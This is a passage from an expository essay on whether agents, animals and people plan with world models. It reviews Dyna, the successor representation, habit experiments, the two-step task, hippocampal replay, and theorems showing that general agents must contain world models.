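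Researchers have several ways to limit how much errors build up in a simulation. An agent can carry out only the first action of its plan, observe the result and plan again, which Zhu describes as the typical practice. It can also run many short simulations that start from real situations, as the survey *World Models* (2026) recommends. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that such remedies help but that none eliminates the problem.

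Still, the usable length of a simulation varies. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) made long simulations workable partly by training 100 models of the same world, compared with five in an earlier method. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trained robots inside a learned model and found that longer simulations produced better policies across the range it tested. The proposed explanation is that a longer simulation is more likely to reach a success the robot can learn from. A planner therefore has to weigh the extra error of a longer simulation against the chance of reaching something useful.

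### Dyna: training stored values by simulation

An agent can also simulate before it needs to choose, as the coffee robot did at night. Sutton's design for this is Dyna. The version that uses Q-learning repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real world and observes the reward and the next situation.
2. It corrects the stored value of that action with the Q-learning formula.
3. It records in its world model what the action led to.
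4. It picks a situation and an action, lets the model predict the reward and the next situation, and corrects the stored value as if this had really happened. It does this k times.

Sutton first tested a closely related version, which stores a policy alongside its values, in the grid maze. Without simulation, the agent had learned only the last move before the goal by the middle of its second trip. With k at 100, the agent had learned much of the route by then, and it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Both agents had the same real experience, but the second used each piece of it many times.

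At the fork, if a Dyna animal has just eaten and the food is now worth only 1, six simulated trips to the left are enough to bring the stored value of turning left below 6. The animal then turns right on its first real trip, as a planner would. But simulation takes time, and Russek and colleagues found that with too few simulated updates, Dyna does no better than ordinary model-free learning.

Dyna can also be misled by an outdated model. In another experiment, Sutton let the agents learn a long path and then opened a shortcut. Most of them never found it, because their models still had a wall there and nothing made them check. The exception was an agent that added a bonus to the value of any action it hadn't tried for a long time. But the bonus slightly reduced the reward it earned while the maze stayed the same.

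Modern systems use the same idea on a larger scale: as Zhu describes, researchers amortise planning by training a policy inside a learned simulator.

### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed storing something between a value and a world model. The original aim was better generalisation: two situations should count as similar if similar situations tend to follow them. For each situation s, the agent stores a row of numbers M(s,s′), one for every situation s′. Each number is how many times the agent can expect to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a situation is then

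V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward the agent usually gets in s′. The agent keeps the visits and the rewards separate and multiplies them only when it has to choose.

The agent can learn the expected visits much as Q-learning learns values. After a move from s to s′, it moves the row for s a fraction of the way toward the sum of one visit to s and γ times the row for s′. The expected visits to distant situations build up over many trips, so the agent never has to simulate them.

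Suppose γ is 1 and a long corridor leads from the fork to the reward on each side. The row for the start of the left corridor contains one visit to the food and none to the water, so the value of that corridor is 10. Once the animal has eaten, R for the food drops to 1, the corridor's value drops with it, and the animal turns right at once.

Now suppose the animal is still hungry, but the experimenter has locked a door at the far end of the left corridor. The experimenter carries the animal to the door and lets it find that the door is locked. The animal corrects the row for the place beside the door, but the row for the start of the corridor still predicts a visit to the food. Back at the fork, the animal still values left at 10 and walks to the locked door. A planner would link the steps and see that left no longer leads to food. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a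 potential mechanism for addiction*, people in experiments have had similar difficulty with changed paths.

The stored visits also depend on the agent's old habits. If it has learned to always turn away from one corner of a maze, its rows predict almost no visits there, so a large new reward in that corner hardly affects its choices. Russek and colleagues simulated all three kinds of change. They also tested a combined design that corrects the stored visits by replaying past experience, as Dyna does for values.

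| Method | New reward in a known place | Blocked path | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model-free learning | fails | fails | fails |
| Successor representation | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Dyna with too little simulation | fails | fails | fails |
| Dyna with enough simulation | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Successor representation with enough replay | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
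| Full model-based planning | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The first column corresponds to Tolman's latent learning experiments. Russek and colleagues point out that most evidence for model-based behaviour in animals and people comes from changes of this kind, so the successor representation could explain much of it. A blocked path is a better test, but an animal with time to rest and replay its experience could pass it too.

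The successor representation lets an agent choose actions with little computation, but it needs a lot of memory because the number of entries is the square of the number of situations. Sutton's maze would need at most 2,916 entries, but a world with a million situations would need a trillion. Researchers can reduce the memory needed by describing situations with a smaller set of features.

### Choosing between the two by uncertainty

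An agent with both stored values and a planner needs a way to decide which to use when they disagree. Daw and colleagues proposed that it should use whichever is more certain. In their model, each system keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action, and the variance of that distribution measures the system's uncertainty. For each action, the agent uses the mean from the system with the smaller variance. It then usually chooses the action with the highest value.

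The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. Stored values make poor use of experience because a reward changes the values of earlier actions only gradually. The planner can apply each new fact to all its calculations immediately, so it is more certain early in training. But a real planner has to take shortcuts, such as ignoring some branches, and Daw and colleagues assumed that every step of search adds some error. After long training in a simple task, the stored values become more certain than the planner's estimates for actions that are several steps from the reward. The planner keeps its advantage for actions close to the reward and in more complicated tasks, where the agent has less experience of each action.

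This explains why habits should form at all, but the explanation depends on the assumed error in search. Without that error, the agent would have no reason to switch from planning to stored values. The rule also can't prevent every mistake. Suppose that after a thousand trips to the fork, the variance is 0.2 for the stored value of left and 0.5 for the planner's estimate. The animal then eats. Its stored value is now badly wrong, but the variance is still 0.2, because the animal has made no trip that contradicts the value. The rule therefore can't detect the change, and the animal relies on the stored 10, as was sensible on the previous thousand trips, and goes left.

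An agent can use both systems in one decision. Daw and colleagues note that planners commonly search part of the way and use stored values for the rest, as programs that play Go do. With three options at each step, looking two steps ahead means comparing nine sequences, instead of 59,049 for ten steps. The agent can also compare uncertainties during the search and continue only when the likely improvement is worth the time. How well this works after a change depends on where the search stops. At the fork, an animal that searches as far as the food will use the food's new value of 1, but if its search stops in the corridor, it will use the old stored value of 10.

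## How much people and animals simulate before they act

Psychologists test real animals in much the same way as the last section's imaginary animal was tested at the fork. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, they train an animal to work for a food, make the animal dislike that food, and see whether it keeps working. In other experiments, they change the route to a reward or record brain activity while the animal decides.

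### Rats that stop pressing a lever

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then used a drug that causes nausea to make some rats dislike the earned food and others dislike the free food. The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats could not learn from the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. In a later test, the two aversions were about equally strong.

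The law of effect can't explain this, because the nausea had never followed a lever press and so could not have weakened the habit of pressing. The rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced. But they only had to look one step ahead, and perhaps didn't have to look ahead at all, because an agent with a separate value function for each food would also press less for a food as soon as it stopped wanting it.

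After enough training, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The usual explanation, given in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), is that repetition strengthens the link between the box and the response until seeing the box is enough to trigger it. But rats that can choose between two responses during training stay goal-directed even after a lot of practice, and López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite an experiment from 2002 as evidence against the general rule that long training produces habits.

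### Five attempts to create habits in people

By 2018, only one experiment had produced the same change in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 volunteers press keys for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. Those who had practised for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had practised for one day.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments and failed each time. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other signal, and the amount of practice made no significant difference. Two more experiments, one with loud noises and one with imaginary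 coins, also found no evidence that longer practice made people less flexible.

The last two experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The three-day groups pressed the keys 8,642 and 11,407 times on average, and the one-day groups about 2,000 times. The three-day and one-day groups adjusted about equally well to the loss of value.

People do have habits. In these two experiments, people kept pressing for the unwanted snack to some extent, but more practice didn't make them do it more. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. A diary study found that a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days of practice may be far too short. Volunteers who are paying attention may also override a habit that would control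 them when distracted. Tricomi's volunteers were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to override a habit.

Later experiments have had more success at producing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game in which longer training made people less sensitive to a reward losing its value. Yet the most engaged players, who had more practice and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. In 2025, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reported a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour, though the researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and 30 per cent from another. Habits in people therefore seem real but easy to suppress, and repetition only partly determines whether they show.

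### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives only a few informative choices per person. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that gives about 200 (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). On each trial, the participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one screen, say a blue one, 70 per cent of the time and to a pink one the other 30 per cent. B has the opposite odds. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly throughout the experiment, but the 70/30 odds stay fixed.

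Trials with a rare transition help distinguish the two methods. Suppose a participant chooses A, unexpectedly lands on pink, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A came before the reward. A model-based learner instead raises its estimate of pink's value. If both screens were worth 0.5 and the win raises pink to 0.6, A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, while B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the model-based learner should switch to B. If the participant had lost on pink, the two methods would again disagree, but the model-based learner would favour A.

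| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | favours A | favours A |
| Usual screen, no win | favours B | favours B |
| Rare screen, win | favours A | favours B |
| Rare screen, no win | favours B | favours A |

As a group, the 17 participants showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as the model-free method predicts, but this effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as the model-based method predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Individually, 14 people showed the model-free pattern and ten showed the model-based pattern, including seven who showed both.

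The ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, responds to the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. Brain scans showed that this signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, although researchers had assumed that it came from a purely model-free system. The signal was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that each brain has two separate learners that compete for control.

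Later studies have also found mixtures. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, the average weight was 0.63 on a scale from 0 (one pure method) to 1 (the other). The mixture can shift with experience. *When models matter* (2026) varied how often the starting situation changed from one trial to the next, and people who had seen more changes were more model-based in a later test. This makes sense because knowing where each choice leads still helps when the starting situation changes, unlike a value learned in the previous one.

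The evidence doesn't support treating the model-free part of the mixture as habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people with a higher model-based score adjusted better to devaluation, while the model-free score did not predict how well people adjusted. The phone-app study even linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour.

### Habits that imitate planning

A learner with the right stimuli can produce the model-based pattern without looking ahead. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that treats the last trial's color and outcome as the stimulus for its next choice. It learns four fixed responses, choosing A after a win on blue or a loss on pink, and B after a win on pink or a loss on blue. These responses match the model-based column of the table, but the agent learned them from reward alone and never predicts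 where A or B will lead.

This agent can be distinguished from a planner because it uses only the last trial, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones. But Akam and colleagues also built an agent that gradually learns which screen is currently more likely to give a reward and has a fixed response for each possibility. Its choices looked very like a planner's, and it won about as often. Only a detailed comparison of how well each model fitted the whole sequence of choices could distinguish the two.

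The original task also gives people little reason to plan. In the simulations, a planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, and neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first choice at random. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning doesn't improve performance on this task. When Akam and colleagues made the odds more extreme and simplified the second step, the planner won 64.9 per cent of the time and the simple learner 59.4 per cent. These changes make planning worthwhile, but they also reward habits that produce similar choices.

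This criticism matters most for animals, which may need thousands of trials to learn the task and so have time to acquire such habits. Experimenters usually tell people about the task's structure in advance, and Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence that people who know the structure use model-based strategies. For animals, the best remedy is to change where the first choices lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, the habit "won on pink, so choose B" produces the wrong choice, but a planner can choose correctly once it updates its model.

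### Planners with the wrong model

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a planner who misunderstands the task can look model-free. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on pink, wins, and wrongly concludes that A now leads to pink. Choosing A again is then a sensible plan. If the participant had lost, the same belief would be a reason to avoid A. Someone who reasoned like this on every trial would show the reward effect that researchers take as the sign of model-free learning. Akam and colleagues found something similar in a simulated planner whose beliefs about the transitions depended mostly on the latest one.

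Feher da Silva and Hare (2019), in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners*, found that many participants misunderstand the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects. In one version, participants were cast as musicians who flew on a magic carpet to one of two mountains and played for genies, and the story explained why the carpet sometimes landed on the wrong mountain. With these instructions, people's choices became almost entirely model-based.

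The result may not be robust. Other researchers gave 59 students the same story and again found a mixture, even after excluding those who failed questions about the rules. For a second group of 59, the options stayed in fixed positions on the screen, so each symbol always went with the same movement. The effect of reward was slightly stronger in this group, as expected if part of that effect comes from links between stimuli and movements. Clearer instructions do seem to matter, but they probably don't remove all model-free learning. At the very least, the 61 per cent in the original study is an unreliable estimate of how much people rely on stored values.

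### Changed rewards and changed paths

Even truly model-based choices in the two-step task require predicting only one transition. With a longer sequence, researchers can test whether people connect several steps when they choose. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared a change in rewards with a change in the path. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* gives a clear account of this kind of experiment. People first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. For example, picture 1 leads to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which is worth 10, while picture 2 leads to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which is worth 1. People then see only the second half of each sequence, with one of two changes. In one condition, the rewards are swapped, so picture 5 is worth 1 and picture 6 is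 worth 10. In the other, the last pictures are swapped, so picture 3 leads to picture 6 and picture 4 leads to picture 5. Finally, people choose between pictures 1 and 2.

Picture 2 is now the better choice in both conditions. A full planner would adapt to both changes equally easily. People adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed paths, as the successor representation predicts. But they also adapted to changed paths to some extent, which the successor representation alone can't explain. They may have planned a little when they chose, or they may have replayed the sequences beforehand and updated what they had stored.

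A later brain-imaging experiment provides evidence for this kind of replay. People whose brain activity during rest showed more signs of earlier pictures were better at changing their choices afterwards. Hamrick (2019) notes in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* that people can also improve at a physical skill such as throwing by practising it in their imagination. In both cases, the simulation happens before the person has to act.

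### Looking further ahead in a board game

A board game is a better test of planning over many steps. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a two-player game in which players try to get four tokens in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is new to players and its rules are simple, but playing it well requires looking several moves ahead. Chess is so complex that it is hard to measure how far ahead a player looks, while most laboratory tasks involve only a few steps.

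Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so the researchers inferred it by fitting a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by recognising patterns, such as three tokens in a row with a free square beside them, and searches possible continuations before choosing a move. In an earlier version of the work, van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) also checked the model against how long people took to move and where they looked.

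As players gained experience, their moves were best explained by deeper search. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, presents this as evidence in an old debate about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or look ahead. But the players improved at both together. According to SciTechDaily, the results showed that better planning comes from recognising patterns more quickly and accurately. This supports the premise that recognition must guide search, because a player who reliably notices threats can spend less effort on bad moves and follow good ones further. The deeper search also counts against the assumption that practice always replaces planning with stored responses. However, these players had far less practice than a chess master, and search might become less important after years of play.

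### What happens in a rat's brain at a fork

Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fires when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers who know which place each cell responds to can work out the rat's position from the activity of many cells. Sometimes that activity corresponds to a place where the rat isn't.

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded these cells while rats ran through a maze. When a rat paused at a difficult choice point, the position represented by its cells sometimes swept ahead of it, down one arm and then down the other. Guthrie had complained that Tolman's theory left the rat buried in thought at just such a point. Hamrick says these forward sequences last roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, short enough for a rat to consider several routes during a brief pause.

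Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found longer sequences in 2013. Their rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 small wells and had to keep returning to one of them. Before a rat set off for that well, the cells often fired in an order that traced a path to it from the rat's location. The rat then tended to follow a similar path, even when it had never made that trip before. This is close to what planning by simulation would look like, but a rat could produce a single path to a known goal without comparing alternatives.

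Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported evidence against this interpretation in 2021. Their rats had to find out which of several arms of a maze contained a reward, keep going back to it, and start searching again when the reward moved. Just before each choice, the replayed sequences did not favour the arm the rat was about to enter. They more often represented arms where it had found a reward in the past and arms it hadn't visited recently. The researchers concluded that replay helps to store memories and doesn't directly guide the next choice.

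If replay is unrelated to the arm the rat chooses, it probably isn't how the rat chooses. A planner also simulates options it rejects, but over many trials its simulations should still be related to its choices. Gillespie's result is weaker evidence about Johnson and Redish's sweeps, because this kind of replay happens in brief bursts when a rat is still or resting, while the sweeps occur in a different state of the hippocampus. The sweeps are also incomplete evidence of planning, because they show that the brain represents a place ahead but not that it rates that place or uses the rating.

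Brain imaging has found signs that people look ahead too. Twenty volunteers played a version of the two-step task with pictures of faces, tools, body parts and scenes, which activate different areas of the brain. As they chose, their brain activity reflected the pictures that lay ahead, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This is a correlation, but it is some of the best evidence that people make model-based choices by predicting outcomes as they choose, and not only by replaying experiences beforehand.

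### Sceptics about human planning

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled people mostly don't plan. He thought that a beginner follows rules and thinks about each step, but an experienced driver or carpenter does what the situation requires without working it out first. Dreyfus called this *skilled coping*, and thought that people deliberate mainly when something goes wrong or the situation is unfamiliar. He and his brother Stuart described an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. Kaplan still held his own against another strong player.

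The experiment shows how much trained perception can do when there is hardly any time or attention for search. It doesn't show that Kaplan would play equally well against the best players in a slow game. It also doesn't rule out fast, unconscious look-ahead, since someone can be unaware of a process that takes a fifth of a second. Dreyfus's view is compatible with much of the argument for planning, because he expected people to deliberate in new situations, which is where planning is supposed to be necessary. His challenge is that most people greatly overestimate how much of intelligent life consists of such situations, and he was probably right.

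A more radical view is that even long-term planning is mostly socially learned habit. A student who looks at universities near the end of school seems to be planning a career, but may be looking because everyone else is. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may be following a custom, without imagining the week in between. On this view, human behaviour looks far-sighted because people copy those who succeed, so customs that serve long-term goals spread over many generations, even if nobody who follows them understands why they work.

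This explains something that simple reward learning can't, since a cake that arrives a week later does little to reinforce ordering it. Many people have surely also adopted a plan without working it out. But a belief such as "if I order a cake, one will arrive" predicts the result of an action, so by the definition used here it is part of a world model, wherever the person got it. The theory also explains little about the board game, where players look several moves ahead in positions that no custom covers. It is most plausible for plans that take months or years, which laboratory experiments have hardly tested.

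### Evidence that would tell the views apart

The most useful experiment would change a path rather than a reward, and require the animal to choose in a situation it had never practised. If the animal adapts only after a rest, it probably used the rest to update its stored values. If it adapts immediately, simulation at the moment of choice becomes much more likely. Researchers could then interrupt the forward sequences during the pause before the choice. If the animal relies on simulation, the interruption should impair its choices in new situations but not in familiar ones.

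The mouse experiment with swapped transitions provides evidence of cause and effect, though only for predictions one step ahead. When the researchers suppressed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the mice made less use of what they had learned about where actions lead, but rewards still reinforced their choices.

The theory of socially learned planning needs a different test, using unfamiliar problems that take weeks to solve and have no custom to copy. If the theory is right, people should do badly until they see someone else succeed. They should also keep following a familiar custom after learning a fact that makes it pointless. For example, they should still order a cake a week ahead from a bakery they know will be closed on the day of the party.

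## Whether a general agent must have a model of its world

Experiments on rats and people can show whether those species simulate outcomes, but the question about general intelligence covers every possible agent, including ones nobody has built. Some researchers have therefore looked for a proof that a capable agent must have a world model. Others have built machines that seem to do well without one.

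The best-known machines of this kind are the robots Rodney Brooks describes in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), which moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Each consisted of many simple parts that worked in parallel and connected sensing directly to action, with no central description of the world. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. A robot can check whether a door is open with its sensors, whose readings will be more up to date than anything in its memory.

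But the robot learns only about the present by looking. It can learn from the world what an action leads to only by taking the action, which may be slow or do damage. Brooks was also less hostile to inner models than the slogan suggests. A later history of the work, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him telling critics that a robot can have representations that are "partial models of the world". The open question is how much of a model an agent needs for a given level of ability.

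### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem appeared to answer this question. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of it. They inferred that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

Their setup has a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. For a thermostat, these are the weather, the heating and the temperature of the room. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable, as measured by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

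The proof is short. Suppose that in the same weather, a thermostat sometimes brings the room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 18. If 20 is the more common temperature overall, the thermostat could make the outcome more predictable by always bringing the room to 20 in that weather, so it isn't the best regulator. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system. It could still vary randomly between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity, so the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state.

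Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule from states to actions a model. This definition is weak because a fixed rule can ignore the state. If a room is so well insulated that low heat keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, a heater stuck on low is a perfect regulator, and by their definition it is a model of the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an online guide to the proof, concludes that the theorem establishes little about models in the ordinary sense. The guide also notes that a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would meet the entropy criterion.

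In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues note that artificial life researchers have made many systems that do their tasks without any apparent model. They prove a different result, about how an observer can interpret a system that regulates successfully, but such an interpretation doesn't show that the system contains accurate information about its world.

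John Wentworth's online essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* describes conditions that would force a regulator to store something like a model. The regulator receives information about the system, keeps a summary of that information, and is only later given one of many possible tasks. The summary has to be as small as possible while still allowing the best choice in every task. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary must contain the probability of each possible state of the system, given what the regulator has observed. The coffee robot is in a similar position if it inspects the building at night without knowing what its owner will ask for in the morning. It must store a description of how things are, but planning also requires predictions of what actions will do.

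### The theorem about general agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about those predictions. It implies that model-free agents that can do many kinds of tasks must have learned a world model if they are good enough at enough goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such agents seem to support Brooks.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Because of this last condition, the theorem doesn't apply to a world with irreversible accidents, such as one where a broken cup stays broken.

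A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, for example, and has to be met now, at the next step or at some time in the future. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal consists of two alternative sequences, each with three sub-goals. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which here is three.

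The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, and that it doesn't choose at random. It assumes nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

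Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see what the agent chooses for each goal can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent and a P of 0.3, the error is at most about 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 101. Even a poor agent must have an accurate model if it can maintain its level of success at great enough depth. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 1,001 the error is also at most about 0.065.

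The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.014, which is more than P. An almost perfect agent could therefore act as if a fault that occurs once in a hundred tries never happened. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited goals may not need to learn such transitions, but in practice a rare fault can matter most.

### How an agent's bets reveal a probability

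In the proof, the agent has to bet on how often an action will succeed. Suppose the coffee robot has to push open a stiff door that a spring closes again, and each push succeeds with a probability of 0.3. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can turn left, then push the door ten times with at most k successes, or turn right, then push it ten times with more than k. It can't influence the number of successes, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative with its first turn.

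| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An observer who doesn't know how stiff the door is gives the robot this goal for each value of k and watches the first turn. A perfect robot turns right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. This switch happens only if the probability of success is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Dividing 3 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3, which in this case is exactly right. The robot's first turn shows which bet it has chosen, so it doesn't have to push the door.

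A goal with ten pushes has depth 21. The first turn is one sub-goal, and each push adds two more, one to go to the door and push it and one to get the specified result. This is why the formula contains n − 1 and a factor of 2. By this formula, a perfect agent's switch is at most one standard deviation from the average number of successes.

An imperfect robot can sometimes choose the worse bet. When k is 2, the worse bet is 62 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one, and when k is 3, it is only 54 per cent as likely. A robot with a δ below 0.38 must therefore choose the better bet in both cases, so it switches in the same place as a perfect robot. With a δ of 0.5, the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

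### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern the very next step. It only has to know which action is most likely to achieve each goal. A robot trying to open a door might believe that the left door has a 0.9 chance of opening and the right door 0.8, or that the chances are 0.2 and 0.1. It would choose the left door in both cases, so we can't infer either probability from its choice.

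The proof considers a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, so no pattern of choices can rule this world out, whatever its probabilities. This shows precisely how little a stimulus-response learner can know about its world and still choose well. But even the robot with immediate goals knows something about consequences, because it has to rank its actions for each goal. It lacks the actual probabilities, which it would need to compare one difficult step with two easy ones.

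### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. To extract the agents' models, they used simpler bets, between a run of successes and a run of failures.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked. At a goal depth of 100, the average error was 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.032 for those with 10,000. Deeper goals hardly reduced the error further.

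The remaining error was probably in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The method therefore seems to have extracted nearly everything the agents had learned.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning they had estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used them to choose actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract a model from an agent that has one, even when the agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't test whether a model-free learner would acquire a model.

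### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose partly at random, and few can see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases.

An agent can have a δ of 0.5 on these bets without knowing anything about the door. If it tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", it wins half the time whatever the probabilities are, so it always does at least half as well as the best possible agent. Cifuentes's theorem requires a δ below 0.5, and its guarantee becomes much weaker as δ approaches that limit. The table gives the largest possible error for a P of 0.3 at depth 101.

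| δ | Agent that never chooses at random | Agent that may choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.106 |
| 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.167 |
| 0.49 | 0.091 | 0.254 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | no guarantee |

Cifuentes also proved that the same guarantee holds when the agent can't fully observe its state. Surprisingly, this includes an agent in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. The robot only has to know which bet is better. After its first turn, it can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door ten times, though it may never notice that it has achieved the goal.

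This makes the result less impressive than it sounds. As Cifuentes points out, if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent in the world where everything looks the same wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a more useful approach to hidden states, in which the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end of one is usually locked. A robot that bets well must remember something about how it reached the corridor it is in, or it would make the same bet in both. It must store the differences between histories that lead to different predictions, but it can ignore any difference that never affects a bet.

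### Whether good betting is the same as generality

The theorem's weakest point as an argument about general intelligence is that its goals almost directly test for the knowledge it says the agent must have. Cifuentes observes that success on these goals depends on one probability and nothing else about the world. An agent that reliably bets well on whether a door will open more than three times in ten must of course have information about how often it opens. The theorem shows exactly how much information such an agent must have, however it is built.

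People might also fail the test. Few of us could say whether a sticking key will turn more than 37 times in 100, though we manage well enough with them. If people count as generally intelligent, either general intelligence doesn't require a low δ on deep goals of this kind, or it requires only a rough model. The formula fits the second possibility, since it allows an error of 0.22 at depth 10.

A defender can reply that a general agent should be able to pursue whatever goal it's given, including an odd one. Some of the relevant goals are also ordinary. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps, each of which could fail, or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to know roughly how likely each option is to work.

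Cifuentes also reduced the number of alternatives in the goals. The bet on ten pushes has 1,024 alternatives, one for each order of successes and failures. Cifuentes's goals have only two, such as "open the door on one push" or "fail on several pushes in a row", which makes the choice much more like an ordinary decision about whether something is worth trying. If each push has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). A perfect agent's choices in these two cases show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

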